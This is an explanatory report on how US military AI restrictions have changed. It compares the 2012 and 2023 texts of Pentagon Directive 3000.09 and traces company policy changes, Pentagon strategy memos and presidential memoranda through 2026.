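# How governments and AI companies have revised their public limits on military AI

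## Who sets limits on military AI and who can change them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to guide drones, sort intelligence, plan supplies and pick out possible targets. Governments began publishing limits on some of these uses in 2012, and AI companies followed a few years later. Many of these limits have since changed. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed a ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped a pledge about weapons in 2025.

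A restriction is a published statement that an organization will not allow some military use of AI, or will allow it only under certain conditions. A revision is any change to the text of a restriction. A clarification is a revision that changes the wording but not the permitted uses. A weakening permits something the earlier restriction forbade, or removes a check it required. An exception or a private contract can also weaken a restriction without changing its public text. Organizations sometimes call a weakening a clarification, so the label is poor evidence of a change's effect.

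How hard a restriction is to weaken depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. The eight most important kinds work as follows in the United States, where the best-known revisions happened.

| Kind of restriction | Who writes it | Who can change it | Notice a change requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government directive (Pentagon Directive 3000.09) | Pentagon policy staff, with the deputy secretary's approval | The Pentagon, by its own choice or on the president's order | Notice to the defense committees of Congress within 30 days, with reasons | Senior officials inside the Pentagon |
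| Presidential memorandum | The president and White House staff | The same president or any later one | None to the public | The president, through the heads of agencies |
| Company principles | The company's leaders | The company's leaders | Usually none | The company itself |
| Usage policy | The company | The company | Whatever its own terms promise | The company, by cutting off a customer |
| Contract term | The vendor and the agency | Normally both together | None to the public | Either party, through a contract claim |
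| Signed industry pledge | The signatories, often with an advocacy group | Any signatory can walk away alone | None | Nobody |
| Non-binding declaration between states | Governments | Any state can withdraw or ignore it | None | Nobody |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature | Congress, by passing another statute | A public bill and a vote | Congress, through hearings and budgets; courts in some cases |

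### How the eight kinds work in practice

A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own personnel. The most important one here is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, first issued in November 2012 as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The people who apply the rule, the person who can waive it and the office that drafts changes to it all answer to the secretary of defense.

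Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive and of any waiver, and to report yearly through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These requirements do not let the committees block a change. The public gets less information. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot check whether a given review took place or what officials decided.

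A presidential memorandum outranks a Pentagon directive, and a president can replace a memorandum by signing a new one. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). One sentence in it rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and the associated guidance. Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so part of the policy is not public. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that a person or company could enforce against the government in court.

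AI companies publish principles, which are promises about their own conduct, such as which products they will decline to build, and usage policies, which set rules for their customers. A company can normally rewrite either one without outside approval, and it usually has no legal duty to point out that it now allows a new military use. Outsiders typically find an unannounced edit, meaning a change the company does not itself point out to the public, by comparing saved copies of the page. A company can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, but nobody outside can make it do so. If its leaders abandon a principle, employees, investors and journalists can do little more than apply pressure.

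The vendor's public page may not bind the military customer, which is often bound instead by an unpublished contract that the two sides negotiated. A contract is harder to change than a policy the vendor can edit alone, since both parties normally have to agree to new terms. But the Pentagon is a large customer and can take its business elsewhere. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such a clause lets the military use an AI product for every legal purpose, with no further limits from the vendor. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The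 June memorandum also targets vendors' practical ability to enforce limits by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system or block its use.

Pledges and declarations on military AI have many signatories but no means of enforcement. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered companies and researchers who promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons, with no inspections or penalties. The nearest equivalent between governments is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later. A treaty would bind its members. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but that forum works by consensus, so a few unwilling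 states can hold up a text. About 30 countries have called for a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support.

Of the eight, a statute is the hardest for the Pentagon to escape, because the department cannot rewrite it. Congress has so far used statutes mainly to demand information and to shape how the Pentagon buys and tests AI. The Institute for Law & AI found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Many aim to speed up adoption, and others order the Pentagon to write its own standards. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that goes further. It would put the directive's human judgment requirement and review process into law and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft was not yet law on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should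 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the act. Even a strong statute would depend largely on Congress for enforcement, because US courts hear a case only from someone who can show a concrete injury, and few people could show one from a breach of a weapons-testing rule.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many restrictions depend on the meaning of "autonomous weapon", a term people use loosely. The Pentagon's definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is.

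A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on an enemy aircraft without further help after the crew selects the target and launches. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track candidates, rank the targets the operator has chosen and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

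An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current debate. By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters on its own, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

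An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Pentagon treats it as a type of autonomous weapon, not a separate category. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. The classification depends on how a military uses the drone. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target. A military that uses the Altius that way has a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone could do more on its own.

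The boundary is unclear in some cases. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

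US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it is often said to forbid them or to always keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person selects each target. A defense official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong about the directive's text, which sets out how officials can approve a weapon that needs no further operator input, but it may be right about practice. Just Security knew of no report that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

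### Why "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no definition

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define this phrase, though it does define "failure", "fielding" and "operating state".

The omission is deliberate. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, saying that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, domain and type of warfare. This argument has considerable merit. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a volley of missiles, and requiring a sailor to approve every shot could lose the ship, while a planner choosing a building to strike may have days. Judgment is also broader than control. According to the Congressional Research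 Service, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not steer it.

The standard does not define what level of human involvement is appropriate, so the Pentagon decides for itself and could accept less next year without changing the text. This makes it harder for anyone outside the department to hold it to the standard.

The Senate committee's draft act is an attempt to fill the gap. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS reported, however, that the draft does not detail what human judgment would look like. Both accounts are fair, because the requirements specify what the equipment must make possible but not how much thought a person must give to a strike.

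### Banning weapons and banning all military use

An AI model that writes software or summarizes documents for a bank can do the same for an army. It can also plan truck repairs, translate intercepted messages or sort satellite reports without being a weapon. A company that bans all military use has to turn down this work, while one that bans only weapons can sell the army its model for most of these jobs. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is narrower still, since it allows weapons whose targets a person selects.

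The difference matters most in targeting. According to NOTUS, systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign in Iran. An article in Just Security cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the US military has used the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform, in targeting since at least 2019. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a model that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile. CSIS would close that gap by treating the whole chain of software and people that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

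A company that replaces a ban on military use with a ban on weapons has weakened its restriction, even if the new text sounds as strict. The exact wording determines whether the new text still covers target recommendations, so it is the first thing to check.

### Main changes, 2012 to 2026

- **November 21, 2012:** The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.
- **May 8, 2017:** The Pentagon amends the directive (Change 1).
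- **June 7, 2018:** Google publishes AI principles that rule out work on weapons.
- **January 25, 2023:** The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09 and cancels the 2012 version.
- **November 9, 2023:** The State Department issues the Political Declaration on military AI.
- **December 22, 2023:** A new defense act obliges the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive.
- **January 10, 2024:** OpenAI removes the ban on military use from its usage policy.
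- **October 24, 2024:** President Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25 on AI.
- **February 4, 2025:** Google removes the weapons pledge from its AI principles.
- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth orders the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms from AI vendors.
- **February and March 2026:** Anthropic rejects contract changes, and the Pentagon acts against the company.
- **June 5, 2026:** President Trump rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and orders an update of Directive 3000.09.
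- **June 10, 2026:** The Senate Armed Services Committee finishes a draft defense act with rules on autonomous weapons.
- **Early September 2026:** The 90-day deadline for the updated directive passes.

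## Comparing two versions of a rule: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Readers can judge whether a revision weakened a restriction by comparing the old and new texts. The organization's own summary covers only what it chose to mention. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is a good rule to practice on because both main versions are public and share most of their structure, and officials described the changes in terms anyone can check.

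### Seven things to check

1. Scope: which systems and activities does the rule cover, and which does it leave out?
2. Verbs: "must" and "will ensure" commit an organization to more than "should" or "will seek".
3. Exemptions: which cases escape the rule, and on what conditions?
4. Approval: who has to agree, and at what stage?
5. Waiver: who can set the rule aside, for what reason, and which parts of it?
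6. Testing: what tests are compulsory, and who decides how much testing is enough?
7. Public reporting: what must the organization tell outsiders about how it applies the rule?

A reader comparing the two versions can mark each difference in wording by whether it makes the rule looser, tighter or leaves it unchanged. If a sentence is looser in one respect and tighter in another, the reader can split it and mark each half. If the effect depends on how officials will read a word, the right mark is "unclear".

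It helps to start from the old text when comparing versions, because a deleted rule leaves no trace in the new one. The choice of old text also matters. Under the original directive of November 2012, the Department of Defense had to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, or it would expire on November 21, 2022. In May 2017 the department issued Change 1, describing the changes in its summary as "administrative" updates to titles and references. Nearly all of them were, but the department also removed the expiry clause, so a comparison of only the 2017 and 2023 texts would miss it. The removal was unannounced, but it did not clearly weaken the directive. An expiry date forces a review, but it would also have ended the restriction if officials had missed it. The 2023 directive replaced the old one two months after the original expiry date.

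### The two versions side by side

This table compares the original 2012 text with the reissue of January 25, 2023.

| Check | November 2012 | January 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: systems that are not weapons | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded | Unchanged |
| Scope: "specific target group" | No definition | Defined; a type of target does not count | Tighter |
| Verbs: what testing achieves | Will "ensure" that weapons work as expected | Will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
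| Verbs: a weapon that cannot finish as intended | Stops, or "seeks" operator input | Stops, or "obtains" operator input | Tighter |
| Verbs: limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints | Tighter |
| Exemption: defending crewed bases and vehicles | Static or onboard defense | Also networked defense from elsewhere | Looser |
| Exemption: defending uncrewed vehicles | None | New exemption | Looser |
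| Approval: number of senior officials | Three at each of two stages | Three at each of two stages | Unchanged |
| Approval: changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule | New review if the change is substantial | Tighter |
| Waiver: legal review | Protected from the waiver | No longer protected | Looser |
| Testing: software changes after the main test | Tests for any change | "Appropriate" tests, partly at the test director's direction | Looser |
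| Testing: weapons that use AI | No specific rule | Extra tests and ethical principles | Tighter |
| Public reporting of reviews | None | None | Unchanged |

### Changes of wording

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and the 2023 version changed the last words to "an operator". This is a harmless clarification, because the glossary of each version defines an operator as a person. It is still the edit most likely to alarm a reader, since out of context it could suggest that a machine might fill the role. The 2023 version also changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" and "manned" to phrases such as "with onboard personnel", and it kept "appropriate levels of human judgment". The definition now depends on the glossary entry to specify a human, so anyone comparing a later version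 should check that the entry is still there.

The effect of a subtler edit is harder to judge. The 2012 glossary described target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the 2023 glossary describes it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination is a decision, while an identification might only mean recognizing an object. More weapons need review if a weapon that recognizes targets now counts as selecting them, but fewer do if an operator who merely identifies a group now counts as having selected it. The rest of the text doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

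The revised directive also replaces "shall" with "will" almost everywhere. This matters little, because the 2012 text already used "will" for binding duties such as testing, and the approval rule still uses "must". The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" matters more, because it weakens the commitment and leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The new wording is defensible, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. A new glossary passage similarly loosens the standard by defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

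Other definitions make the rule firmer. The 2012 version required review "before formal development" and "before fielding" without defining either stage. Fielding now covers any operational use, including the use of prototypes, so a program office can't avoid review by calling a weapon's use in war a demonstration. For major programs, formal development now starts at the milestone that opens full engineering work. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Early research falls outside the review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

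### The senior review and its exemptions

Under the 2012 version, the same three officials reviewed a weapon before development and again before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon later split the acquisition job in two. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for research and engineering takes part in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The under secretary for policy remains in both, and the vice chairman, the second-highest-ranking US officer, replaces the chairman. All three officials must still approve the weapon at each stage.

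The list of items reviewers must verify in the first review grew from five to seven. One new item is that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to "non-targets", meaning people and things the commander does not intend to hit. Before fielding, reviewers must now also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

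Two further changes bring more weapons into the review. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode now needs approval even if its crew would normally use the semi-autonomous one. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The second rule is important for software that engineers update often, though the Pentagon itself decides which differences are substantial.

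The 2023 version, however, widened one of the exemptions from senior review. Both versions exempt semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) to objects. In 2012 the defensive exemption covered static defense of crewed bases and onboard defense of crewed vehicles. The 2023 version adds "networked defense", so a launcher on a distant ship could defend a base without needing the review.

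Under a new exemption, supervised autonomous weapons need no senior review when they engage objects to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The 2012 version had no separate exemption for this. There is a practical case for one, because navies and air forces now deploy many more drones, and there may be as little time to defend a drone as a crewed ship. But the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles is limited to "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and neither phrase appears in the exemption for drones. The text does not specify how far from the drone the weapon may strike, or whether an attack must have begun.

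The 2012 version barred supervised weapons under the defensive exemption from "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limits them to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The two wordings have much the same effect, and neither clearly protects a vehicle's crew when the weapon selects the vehicle as equipment.

Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms "must be designed" so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage new targets by themselves. The 2023 version drops that sentence. A drone built to pick new targets after losing its link would still need senior approval, because it would have an autonomous mode. However, the directive no longer has a specific design requirement for a drone that is not intended to work that way but might do so through a fault. Only the general rules on testing and failure now cover that case.

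### The waiver

Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version allowed this "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version drops that exception, so the deputy secretary can waive everything in the section on senior review, including the requirement to complete a legal review before fielding.

The Pentagon could answer that a lawyer still checks every weapon against the law of war, because another paragraph, which the waiver does not reach, requires a legal review whenever it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Even on that reading, dropping ten words from the earlier text weakened the rule, because the three senior officials no longer need to see the result of the review before they field the weapon.

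The other edits to the waiver are smaller. "Urgent military operational need" became "urgent military need". The 2012 version let the policy under secretary, the acquisition under secretary "and" the chairman request a waiver, which could be read as requiring all three to ask together. The 2023 version lets any one of four officials request one. Neither version limits how long a waiver lasts.

### Testing, ethical principles and procedure

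The new testing rules apply no matter how the Pentagon buys a weapon, including through fast purchasing routes that receive less oversight. They add repeated cyber tests, as well as tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data. The rules are more flexible, however, about changes made after the main operational test. The 2012 version required full testing of each new operating state, meaning each new condition the software could be in. The new version requires "appropriate and tailored" testing set by the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's weapons tests.

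The strength of the rule therefore depends on the strength of that office. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Comparing the texts would not show this, because the same wording can result in much less testing from one year to the next.

The 2023 version also requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of the wording, such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", is too general to rule out any weapon. The governable principle is more concrete because it calls for the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles already applied to the department's AI, so the main gain is that reviewers must now check a weapon's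 AI against them before approving it. The principles do not apply to a weapon whose autonomy comes from ordinary programmed rules rather than AI.

A one-page flowchart now helps program managers work out whether they need the review. It adds no rule, but it is useful evidence of how the drafters interpreted the directive. The box for crewed platforms mentions time-critical or saturation attacks and the box for uncrewed ones does not, so the directive's omission of that condition for uncrewed platforms was probably deliberate. The chart also leaves out the waiver, and its last box for a weapon that fails the review reads "Do not develop or field the system".

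The 2023 directive created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with staff from the offices that review, test and buy weapons and give legal advice on them. Only government employees and serving members of the military can belong to it. The group advises program managers on whether they need a review and helps the senior officials conduct one. It probably makes the process more consistent, but it cannot block a weapon and does not change what the Pentagon may build.

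### Was it "not a major policy change"?

The Department of Defense announced the reissue in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which attributed it to changes in the department, changes in the world, and internal deadlines for updating directives. The release listed the main requirements, but not the new exemption or the change to the waiver. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for the department's own news service, Garamone (2023) wrote more bluntly that "the core of the directive remains unchanged."

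Horowitz told reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported, and described the edits as relatively minor clarifications and refinements. Horowitz attributed the timing to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", because the department must reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

That explanation of the timing fits the record, since the original text was due to expire in November 2022. The claim about the content is half right. The main structure is the same: no weapon is banned, designers must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment, and unusual weapons need two rounds of senior approval. Many edits only explain what the old text left vague, and several make it stricter. But the exemption for defending drones, the extension to networked defense and the change to the waiver go beyond clarification, because each lets the Pentagon do something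 without a check that the 2012 version required. Overall, the 2023 version is stricter in more places than it is looser, but the press release did not mention these three weakenings.

The changes that tighten the directive do not cancel out those that loosen it, because a tighter definition of a target group does not help a person harmed by a weapon that skipped review under the drone exemption.

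Outside experts also disagreed about how much had changed. The introduction to an annotated copy of the new directive by Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called it the first major policy update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, saw less change, writing that the new directive "does not radically change" the old one. It accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of such weapons.

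This objection dates back to the directive's release. The first version came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The review recognized the directive as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, writing for a group of scholars that campaigns against such weapons, was more critical in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). He saw the directive as a rejection of the call for a ban and a presumption that the United States would go ahead and use the weapons.

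Defenders of the directive reply that it never banned any weapon. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said. This is true of both versions, so the Pentagon did not lift a ban on killer robots in 2023, as is commonly believed. The reply is a weaker answer to the critics' main complaint, which is that there should be a ban. It does not address the waiver and the exemptions at all, because removing a check weakens a restriction whether or not the restriction contains a ban. A legislator who would settle for careful review should therefore care a great deal about the differences between the 2012 and 2023 texts, though they matter little to one who wants a ban.

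### Why outsiders cannot count the reviews

The public has no way to know whether weapons go through the review process, because neither version requires the Pentagon to publish how many it has reviewed, approved, rejected or waived. Requests go to an office inside the policy staff, and the working group has no duty to report to the public. The 2023 version asks officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, but those records are internal. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

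Even a published total would be hard to interpret. If the Pentagon announced that it had approved no autonomous weapons, that might mean that nobody had proposed one, that program managers had used the exemptions, that the deputy secretary had waived the review, or that the weapons were still in early research. It might also mean that the military intended the weapons only for semi-autonomous use, in which case they would need no senior review even if they could operate fully autonomously. The directive tells commanders to get approval before changing how troops use such a weapon, but the change might not be visible from outside.

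A useful disclosure rule would therefore require yearly counts of reviews begun, approvals and refusals at each stage, waivers, and exemptions claimed under each heading. None of these counts would reveal how a particular weapon works. Congress now receives yearly reports on approvals and deployments, which may give legislators some of this information, but a journalist or a procurement officer elsewhere cannot rely on seeing those reports.

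### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline at September 3. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by June 26. The senator wanted to know:

- how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons, or AI systems that recommend targets, from causing friendly fire
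- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might exploit autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights abroad
- how it was balancing speed against foreign manipulation of the weapons
- what protected civilians in host countries
- whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory
- who was responsible for limiting civilian harm, including at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon unit

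Gallego's argument is practical because it rests on the safety of American troops rather than on ethics. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians so that the host government expels US forces. The questions about target recommendations are also relevant, since the 2023 version expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. But most of the six questions ask what the Pentagon is doing about a risk, which an official can answer with general reassurance, and none asks for the new text to be made public. Questions based on a comparison of the two versions would be harder to evade, such as whether the deputy secretary will be able to waive the legal review, whether the drone exemption will require an attack in progress, and whether any weapon that needs two approvals today will need fewer under the new version.

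Analysts mostly proposed changing the definitions. Just Security argued in July that the directive should be updated rather than overhauled. It wanted the Pentagon to specify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined, and suggested that broad classes such as "any hostile soldier" might be too wide. The 2023 glossary is stricter than the article implies, since it already rules out a general class of targets. The more important gap is that it doesn't cover what happens when a group selected by an operator breaks up. Just Security also asked where AI agents fit under the directive if they plan and carry out several steps of an operation, including proposing courses of action to commanders.

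The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system goes further. Measured by the seven checks, it would greatly tighten the rule by widening its scope, because software now outside the directive would face its tests and reviews. It would also be burdensome, because the same software may support many weapons and change every few weeks. Reviewers would have to decide which updates were substantial, or the backlog of reviews would defeat the proposal's purpose.

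The Senate committee's draft defense act would write the 2023 review process into law and set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If Congress passed it, there would be a third version of the rule to compare, and the waiver would be the first provision to check.

No reissued directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline by finishing a text without releasing it, or by posting one without an announcement, as Gubrud thought it had done in 2012, when the directive was "quietly released". Readers can check the Pentagon's Directives Division website, where the first page of a new version should name the version it cancels. The defense committees may also know, because the Pentagon must notify them of any change within 30 days.

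Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organization that would use these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. An internal memo of November 30 set a target of October 1, 2027 for its first operations, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners want the command to have "service-like authorities," including the power to acquire weapons. They wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

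The 2023 text assigns the duty to submit weapons for senior review to the military departments, the special operations command and the defense agencies. A new command that buys its own weapons is not on that list. The general rule that autonomous weapons need approval would still apply to it, but no one there would have the duty to submit them for review. Readers of the next version can check whether the list includes such a command.

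## Checking the orders around a rule: US military AI policy in 2025 and 2026

US policy on AI in weapons changed in 2025 and 2026, even though the text of Directive 3000.09 has not publicly changed since January 2023. The secretary of defense gave the term "responsible AI" a new meaning and created a board that can set aside department rules. The president then repealed a list of banned uses that covered some software the directive leaves out.

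Comparing two versions of a rule therefore also requires reading the documents around it. A higher order can override the rule, and another policy may supply a safeguard the rule lacks. Contract templates and staffing affect whether anyone applies it.

### The October 2024 list of prohibited uses

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (archived by the American Presidency Project), which directed the government to develop safeguards for its own use of AI. The specific limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), so searching only the memorandum would miss them.

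The framework banned nine uses of AI in national security systems. Most of the bans protected civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Two bans directly concerned war. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

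The casualty rule partly filled the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for targeting software. The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the directive, so the two documents were meant to work together.

The framework also had a longer list of "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that agencies could pursue these only under detailed guardrails, including assessing the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and training its operators. They were not supposed to use a system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these safeguards for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nine bans. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of waivers every year, which the directive has never required.

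The framework had weaknesses. It banned using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing certain things, so it arguably didn't cover a system that did them by accident. Two of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Agencies had 180 days to start applying the safeguards for high-impact uses, so the deadline fell in April 2025, three months after President Trump took office.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

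On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a six-page AI strategy, published by the Department of War (2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models available to troops within 30 days of public release. The memo also launched seven flagship projects, one of which develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

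In a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth redefined the term. The Pentagon had used it for its approach to applying its five ethical principles when it builds and uses AI. The section does not mention those principles. It bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and it calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

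This goes beyond clarification, because "responsible AI" used to place duties on the Pentagon and now places them on its suppliers. Hegseth did not repeal the ethical principles, and Directive 3000.09 still requires AI in weapons to follow them, so department policy now contains two different meanings of the term. The heading has already influenced how others describe the change. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the word "clarified" for this part of the strategy.

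Hegseth also gave the Pentagon 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo assigns this job to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, although Defense One (2026) reported that it belonged to the under secretary for research and engineering.

A less noticed provision of the memo sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress did not write into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory rule, and the memo does not exempt it. Read literally, the memo lets the board waive the directive's testing rules, and even the senior review that only the deputy secretary can waive under the directive. The Pentagon could reply that the directive's specific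 waiver procedure takes priority over the board's general authority, which is the more natural legal reading. The department would have to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive, but not of waivers of its other AI guidance.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for setting up the board. His office also holds one of the three votes in the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

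Finally, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. That order could change many lower-level documents, each too minor for a press release.

Recent Pentagon guidance shows how such orders reach the people who sign contracts. In 2025 Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI", and the White House budget office followed it with a memo to agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers templates that turn the order and the memo into terms for solicitations and contracts. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can tailor the language. A vendor could not learn from the executive order alone which documents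 to hand over.

### What the June 2026 memorandum replaced and kept

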